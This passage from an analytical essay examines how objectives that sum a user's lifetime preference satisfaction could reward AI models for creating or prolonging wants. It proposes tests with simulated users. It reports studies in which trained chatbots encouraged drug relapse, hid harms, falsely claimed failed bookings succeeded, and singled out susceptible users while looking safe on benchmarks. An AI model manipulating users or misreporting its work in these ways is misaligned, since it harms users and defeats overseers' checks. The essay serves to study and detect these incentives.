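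Pettigrew's test therefore uses a weighted average of the person's scores at different times. Only the selves who would live a life score it. If the present self has three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 for the unhappy parent, less than the 120 for remaining child-free. A nudge is legitimate if the life it leads to has the higher average both before and after the nudge, using the weights the person gives their selves at each time.

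With the same weights, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 for the happy parent, and remaining child-free scores 12. The test therefore permits the government to nudge someone who currently prefers not to adopt, although Pettigrew first presents this as a case in which a nudge seems wrong. Before the choice, adopting has the higher average whenever the future self has more than one-thirtieth of the weight. An assistant can pass the test in the same way if it can make the future self very enthusiastic. The taste for puzzles passes whenever the future puzzle lover has any weight, because the present user is indifferent.

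Pettigrew also considers people who have never decided how much weight to give their future selves, or who have no settled preferences about the options. He thinks nudging them requires strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, they would have set their weights and preferences in a way that favored it. This evidence might come from how similar people choose after thinking about it. Without it, Pettigrew opposes the nudge even if the person will later endorse their new ends. He objects to a government using its power to shape what citizens want, which he compares to party propaganda in schools.

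Pettigrew suggests that the objection may extend to other actors with great power over people's lives. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day could be one. The objection gives a stronger reason not to induce a taste for puzzles than the weighted average does, because a user's later enthusiasm doesn't reduce the company's power.

### Requiring every possible self to agree

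Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that gives a veto to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Let EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) be the expected total score when the system follows policy π and every step is scored by the preferences in state of mind θ. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(inaction) for every reachable θ

A state of mind is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable, so Carroll and colleagues add a second condition. The policy must also be Pareto efficient among the unambiguously desirable policies, which means that no other policy in that group scores at least as high under every reachable set of preferences and higher under at least one. The combined objective, called ParetoUD, allows influence that all the person's possible selves accept. This is useful for tutors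 and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is partly to change people.

In practice, inaction is often the only policy that meets this requirement. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at k of H steps, natural Bob's total is 10H − 110k, compared with 10H under inaction. Even one showing makes natural Bob worse off, and influenced Bob's enthusiasm cannot compensate. Diana's case has the same numbers, so her trainer is never allowed to nudge her to exercise.

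This rule may allow a more persuasive assistant to do even less, because it can bring about more states of mind. If it could make the user loathe writing, the preferences of that possible self would count against helping with the novel, even if the user never came to loathe it.

The rule has a different problem when the user is indifferent. The table shows scores for 40 years with and without daily puzzles, according to three possible sets of preferences. Both cases assume the same help with the novel.

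| | Indifferent to puzzles | Loves puzzles (strength 2) | Dislikes puzzles (strength 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No puzzles | 0 | −80 | 40 |
| Daily puzzles | 0 | 80 | −40 |

If only the first two states of mind are reachable, daily puzzles are just as good as no puzzles for the indifferent user and better for the puzzle lover. A policy without puzzles is therefore not Pareto efficient, and ParetoUD requires the assistant to supply them. If daily puzzles create the taste for puzzles, the assistant must create that taste too. Under this rule, the present user's indifference counts as consent, and the benefit goes to a puzzle lover who would otherwise never exist.

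Daily puzzles fail the test if the user could also come to dislike puzzles and would gain nothing else from the policy. The decision then depends on whether the assistant could make the user dislike puzzles, which seems irrelevant to whether it should introduce them. A designer could instead require that the user's present preferences favor each change in wants, not just tolerate it. That would exclude the puzzles but allow the cello. It would also make the present user's approval decisive, so it would have the same disadvantages as asking beforehand.

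ParetoUD treats the craving for sweets similarly. Suppose the user would be indifferent to sweets once the craving had faded. While the user has the craving, they much prefer 40 years of sweets to two. If no one the user could become would object, the assistant must keep supplying sweets. The user might object to the craving itself while being indifferent to sweets, but the reward functions cannot represent this.

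### Protecting the way preferences form

Two 2026 proposals focus more on how people acquire and revise their wants. In Kanwal and Tran's framework, a system maximizes an estimate of the user's well-being, but may use only policies that meet certain conditions, which they call meta-preferences:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between the user's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
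- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the user may be with the whole course of events when they look back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far the system may move the user's preferences from a chosen baseline, both at any one time and in total.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind the user's preferences do not increase.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to do more to preserve the user's options when it is less sure what they want.

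The taste for puzzles could easily meet most of these conditions, and only the limit on influence clearly restricts it. The taste need not conflict with the user's values or involve false beliefs, it leaves their other options open, and the user will approve of it at the end.

One way to measure influence in this framework is to add up, over the years, how far a want's strength differs from its baseline. The taste for puzzles then takes 2 × 40 = 80 units of influence, and prolonging the craving for sweets takes 5 × 38 = 190. Both wants are always satisfied, so each unit adds one point to the lifetime sum. A total limit of 50 units would cap the gain from these wants at 50 points, but the assistant would still have a reason to use all 50 units.

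The cello has a strength of 4 and lasts 30 years, so it uses 120 units but earns only 48 points. A limit on the total high enough to allow the cello would also allow a lifetime of puzzles, and a limit of 3 at any one time would allow the puzzles but forbid the cello. Limiting the amount of influence therefore favors mild, easily satisfied wants over more demanding interests, even ones the user asked for help in finding.

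Inner coherence has a related weakness. If a user craves sweets but disapproves of the craving, the assistant can remove the conflict by helping them lose either the craving or the disapproval. Kanwal and Tran want everyday goals to support deeper commitments, but their suggested measures of disagreement don't specify which side should change. Reflective endorsement doesn't settle this either, because it relies on the user's preferences at the end. The limits on influence and false beliefs would still rule out some ways of changing the user's mind.

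Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that satisfying a want that an AI system induced is not the same as the flourishing that comes from an informed commitment the person endorses and can revise. People also need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, and a say in governing the systems that shape their choices. Ruan would add up gains and losses only above agreed minimum standards, so forty years of satisfied cravings could not make up for the loss of a basic freedom to change one's mind.

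These conditions would probably do more to prevent the prolonged craving than to prevent the taste for puzzles. A user can decline a puzzle or stop doing puzzles whenever they like, but giving up sweets is harder when an assistant mentions dessert every evening when the craving is strongest. Ruan deliberately presents the theory without equations, so a designer would still have to decide how much harder an assistant may make it to refuse.

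Neither proposal gives a formula for adding up a person's wants over a lifetime, so both serve mainly as constraints on a rule that does. If a designer combines them with the lifetime sum, the assistant will look for the highest-scoring wants that meet the conditions, and will still gain by cultivating any approval it needs. Approval is safer as a permission that adds nothing to the score. The designer could combine it with a scoring rule that cancels the gain from creating wants, such as one with a large enough penalty. The assistant could then help the user find an instrument when asked, but would have no reason to seek approval for a taste of its own choosing. Removing the incentive does not prevent the assistant from creating wants as a side effect of pursuing something else, but the approval requirement would cover those too.

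## Testing an assistant for these incentives

An objective can reward an assistant for creating wants even if the assistant never learns to do so in training. A designer can calculate the incentive in advance, but whether a particular system acts on it depends on training, which finds only some of the policies that would score well.

Training turns the incentive into behavior only under certain conditions. The users in training must have wants that can change. The score must cover enough of the later benefit, either because the system plans far ahead or because the company retrains it on the results. The system must also occasionally try influencing what users want, and the training method must credit that behavior for satisfaction that comes much later.

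Current methods often fail one of these conditions. In *PB-GRPO* (2026), which trains chatbots to adapt to people, a language model plays the user for up to eight rounds, and the user's hidden preferences stay fixed. A chatbot trained this way can't learn that offering puzzles creates a taste for them, because none of its users can acquire one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried training language models over as many as ten steps, but training became so unstable that harmful behavior was no more common than with one or two steps. They expect better methods to remove this obstacle.

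A system can also change users' wants when its objective gives it no incentive to. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that planned only one choice ahead pushed users' tastes in the same direction as one that planned further, though less strongly. A designer who sees an assistant create wants therefore can't conclude from that alone that its objective is at fault, and has to compare several assistants trained on different objectives.

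No published study appears to have trained a system on a lifetime sum of preference satisfaction weighted by duration. The closest experiments reward a recommender for engagement over a short series of choices, or a chatbot for ratings of one or two responses. The procedure below adapts their methods to the lifetime sum.

### Estimating the no-assistant baseline

The designer first estimates how users' wants would develop without the assistant. To do this for recommenders, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict how a user's tastes would change next. They used 10,000 records of what users saw and chose, each covering ten choices. They then ran the model forward with a recommender that picked items at random.

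Because the users were simulated, the researchers could compare the model's estimates with the truth. The model estimated that the choices of the recommender trained only for engagement would score 2.05 by users' baseline preferences, but the true score was −1.09. It estimated 3.88 for the recommender that also served initial and baseline preferences, and the true score was 4.57. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimates did not show that the first recommender was serving people things they would not have wanted. An estimated baseline is therefore safer for comparing assistants than for certifying that a particular assistant serves users' baseline preferences.

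For short periods, a company with real users can improve on the model by randomly giving some of them a version of the assistant that answers requests but never raises a subject itself, and giving others access a few months late. These groups show how long a craving usually lasts and how often people abandon a novel without prompting from the assistant. For longer periods, the designer still needs the model.

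### Building the simulated users

Each simulated user needs an ambition, a fading craving and a taste that the assistant can induce, such as the novel, the sweets and the puzzles in the worked example. A language model can write the user's side of the conversation, but a separate program should track the user's wants so that they change only by rules the designer has written down.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) ran 60 simulated users through 60 sessions each, with up to ten turns per session. At one session a month, 60 sessions would cover five years. For them to cover 40 years, each session would have to represent eight months.

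The result depends largely on the rules for how users' wants change. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users tended to adopt tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. A designer should therefore vary how easily tastes form and include users whose wants never change. If an assistant trained only on users with fixed wants still keeps suggesting puzzles, it did not learn to do so by being rewarded for creating a taste for them.

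Some users in the test should behave in ways that conflict with what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models such users facing an algorithm that maximizes engagement time. A deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage, and an impulsive part decides for how long. For example, someone wants calm music while working but listens for longer when the service plays a favorite singer who distracts them. They can train the algorithm to stop playing the singer by refusing to listen, but they give up some immediate enjoyment each time.

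Let r<sub>b</sub> be the user's reward from calm music and r<sub>a</sub> the smaller reward from the singer. If other users' behavior outweighs this user's signal, refusing is worthwhile only if the user looks ahead by more than

r<sub>b</sub> / (r<sub>b</sub> − r<sub>a</sub>)

steps. With rewards of 10 and 8, that is five steps. A more short-sighted user gives in, and the algorithm goes on playing the singer. Shirali shows that a button for signaling disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the singer holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button costs 1, the threshold falls to 3.5 steps.

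In this model, the user's interests never change during a session, but someone looking at the listening record could easily conclude that the algorithm had created a taste for the singer. Including such users in the test lets the designer distinguish an assistant that creates wants from one that misreads them.

### Varying the horizon, the cost and the rule

The designer then trains assistants with different planning horizons, costs of influence and aggregation rules. The calculations for the lifetime sum predict when each kind of influence should appear. Creating the taste for puzzles earns 2 points a year, and prolonging the craving earns 5 points a year after the second. If influencing the user costs K points at the start, influence pays only when the horizon is longer than these limits:

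| Cost of influence (K) | Creating the taste for puzzles | Prolonging the craving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 4 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 6 years |
| 40 | 20 years | 10 years |

For instance, with a cost of 20 and a horizon of eight years, an assistant that maximizes the lifetime sum should prolong the craving but not introduce puzzles. If its behavior changes near the predicted limits as the cost and horizon vary, that is good evidence that it is responding to the incentive. If it introduces puzzles at every horizon, and also does so when trained to serve the no-assistant baseline, the cause is probably something else, such as a tendency learned in earlier training.

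An assistant that never influences anyone is harder to interpret. It may have no incentive to do so, or its training may have failed to find the rewarded behavior. The designer can check by training another assistant, starting from a policy that already mentions dessert every evening. If training strengthens this habit, the incentive exists and the first assistant's training failed to find the behavior.

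### Counting wants created, prolonged and removed

To measure the assistant's effect on wants, the designer simulates each user twice with the same chance events, once with the trained assistant and once with an assistant that does nothing. A want that appears only in the first run counts as created. If a want appears in both runs, extra years in the first count as prolonged and missing years count as removed. The designer should keep the three counts separate, because an assistant that creates a taste for puzzles and talks the user out of a novel leaves the total number of wants unchanged.

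Scoring the assistant's choices by different sets of preferences also helps. Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender scored 5.71 by users' current preferences and 2.01 by their baseline preferences. Planning further ahead raised the score by current preferences by about a third but pushed the score by baseline preferences below zero. The system improved by its own measure mainly by moving users toward tastes that were easier to engage.

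These counts don't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) makes this objection to Carroll and colleagues' use of baseline preferences, since some people like how a recommender changes their tastes. So the test should include a user who asks for help finding an instrument, and record any resulting love of the cello separately from tastes the user didn't ask to develop.

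Averages can hide serious effects on a few people. Suppose only 2% of users are susceptible, and the assistant makes their craving for sweets last an extra 38 years. Averaged over all users, the craving lasts only about nine months longer, which a designer might dismiss as noise.

### Language models trained on simulated feedback

Williams and colleagues found that training can produce this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate users and rate its responses. They then repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, and in three of the four settings it resembled the behavior that the incentives in the worked example favor.

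In a therapy setting, users described temptations such as returning to drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported those temptations. The chatbot learned to encourage them, much as an assistant might prolong a craving. In an advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated later responses more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it contains a creation incentive whose reward comes after only two steps.

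In the third setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the removal incentive led the chatbot to put users off traveling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

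In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried making only 2% of users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training mix, did little to prevent this targeting but made the chatbot look safer on the tests.

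Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had it reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A designer therefore needs to test on conversations like those used in training and examine the effects on each type of user.

The experiments used simulated users, and the conversations were too short for anyone to acquire a lasting want. They show that training can teach an assistant to influence simulated users in ways that increase its reward, but not how often real users would respond in the same way.

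### Checking the findings against real users

The last step is to test whether real people's wants change as the simulation assumes. Researchers can't deliberately give people cravings for 40 years, but a short, supervised trial can test parts of the model. The best example so far is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots whose behavior was more or less relationship-seeking. Participants talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

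The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary by degrees how strongly the chatbots sought a relationship. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet over the month, people with relationship-seeking chatbots felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference tended to grow. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship, but their emotional and social health did not measurably improve.

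This resembles the way wanting separates from liking in addiction, but it is much milder. Of the participants who had daily conversations, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. Some of the increase in wanting may have come from the study ending, since sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

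Kirk and colleagues chose the chatbots' behavior, so the trial doesn't show that training would produce it. But companies usually collect ratings from single conversations, where relationship-seeking chatbots have their greatest advantage. Training on those ratings could therefore produce this behavior even if no training objective covers the following weeks.

A designer can use such a trial to correct the simulation. If real users tire of puzzles after a month, the simulated users should too. The designer then retrains the assistant and repeats the counts, because a small change in how fast tastes fade can determine whether creating them raises lifetime preference satisfaction.

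### Warning signs in use

After release, the company can't see a user's wants directly, but some patterns are worth investigating. Each has innocent explanations as well.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests become narrower and easier | The user has learned what the assistant does well | Ask what the user is pursuing without it |
| A craving outlasts its usual course | Stress, advertising or the season sustains it | Stop mentioning it to a random group of users |
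| Long projects disappear | The user finished, or stopped after honest advice | Ask why, and review what the assistant said |
| Use rises while enjoyment falls | The user needs the assistant for work | Ask about wanting and liking separately |
| Objections to a habit fade | The user has reconsidered | Compare users whose assistants never discuss the habit |

Some signs appear in the assistant's own messages. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that AI companions claimed to need them and kept pressing them to engage more. One user's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Such accounts can't show how common the behavior is, but a company can count how often its assistant brings up a craving or asks a user who is leaving to stay.

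Counting visits can make people look satisfied even when they are enjoying the assistant less. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that emotional dependence on AI companions often occurred with negative feelings. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else.

Abandoned projects are especially hard to interpret, because too much help can also make people give up. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had people solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant skipped 20% of those three problems, while the others skipped 11%. In a second experiment with better controls, the difference was smaller, 10% against 7%, and could have been due to chance.

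In the second experiment, people who had mostly asked for answers skipped 13% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and giving up on a fraction problem is different from losing an ambition. Still, a writer might abandon a novel because the assistant has been writing the difficult chapters, even if it never discouraged the writer. In that case, the assistant would need to help differently, and changing the aggregation rule might do nothing.

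High ratings should not reassure the company. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality, leading them to make value judgments that weren't really theirs, or getting them to act against their values. Users rated these conversations higher than others. Such conversations also became more common over time, though changes in who uses Claude, or what they use it for, could explain some of the increase.

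### Have recommenders changed what people want?

Recommender systems have served billions of people for years, so they may offer evidence on whether such incentives matter in practice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* that algorithms designed to maximize clicks change users' preferences to make the users more predictable. The 2021 blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* called this claim bold and surprising and asked what supported it.

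The skeptics have a good case against the strong version of the claim. After a recommender introduces someone to a new channel, it can predict their next few clicks more easily, even if their underlying tastes haven't changed. And if extreme content attracts clicks immediately, a system would promote it whether or not it changed anyone. To establish Russell's claim, researchers would have to show that tastes changed, that the recommender caused the change, and that training favored the recommender's behavior because of that change.

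The available evidence falls short of this. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for the first three ideas as mixed, partly because nearly every paper defines them differently. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Commercial results don't measure it either. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender trained by reinforcement learning on live feedback, which increased watch time by 0.6%. That increase could have come from matching videos more closely to what people already wanted or from changing what they wanted to watch.

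Ashton and Franklin note that when a system that keeps learning from its users gets better at predicting them, it may have learned their preferences, the users may have changed by themselves, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. The behavior can look the same in each case.

A recent field experiment shows how hard it is to tell what effect an intervention will have on users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the users selected for the campaign, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

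Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and that the recommender supplied more after the campaign revealed their existing interest. The changes in the feed support their claim that the recommender adapted. But it would have adapted in the same way if a week of celebrity videos had given people a new taste for celebrities.

A further experiment could help separate these explanations. After the campaign, the platform could show the same new celebrity video to random members of both groups. People who missed the campaign should like the video about as much as those who saw it if the taste already existed, and less if the campaign created it. A designer can do the same with puzzles by comparing users who have had them at breakfast for months with users trying them for the first time.

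Even this may not give a clear answer for mild tastes, because someone who has never tried puzzles may have no settled preference about them. Ashton and Franklin suggest showing users what the system believes about their tastes and letting them correct it. A user could then say that they don't really like 1970s musicals, despite having watched several. This would correct tastes the system had misread, but it wouldn't reveal that a user had been taught to love puzzles, because that user would truthfully confirm that they love them.
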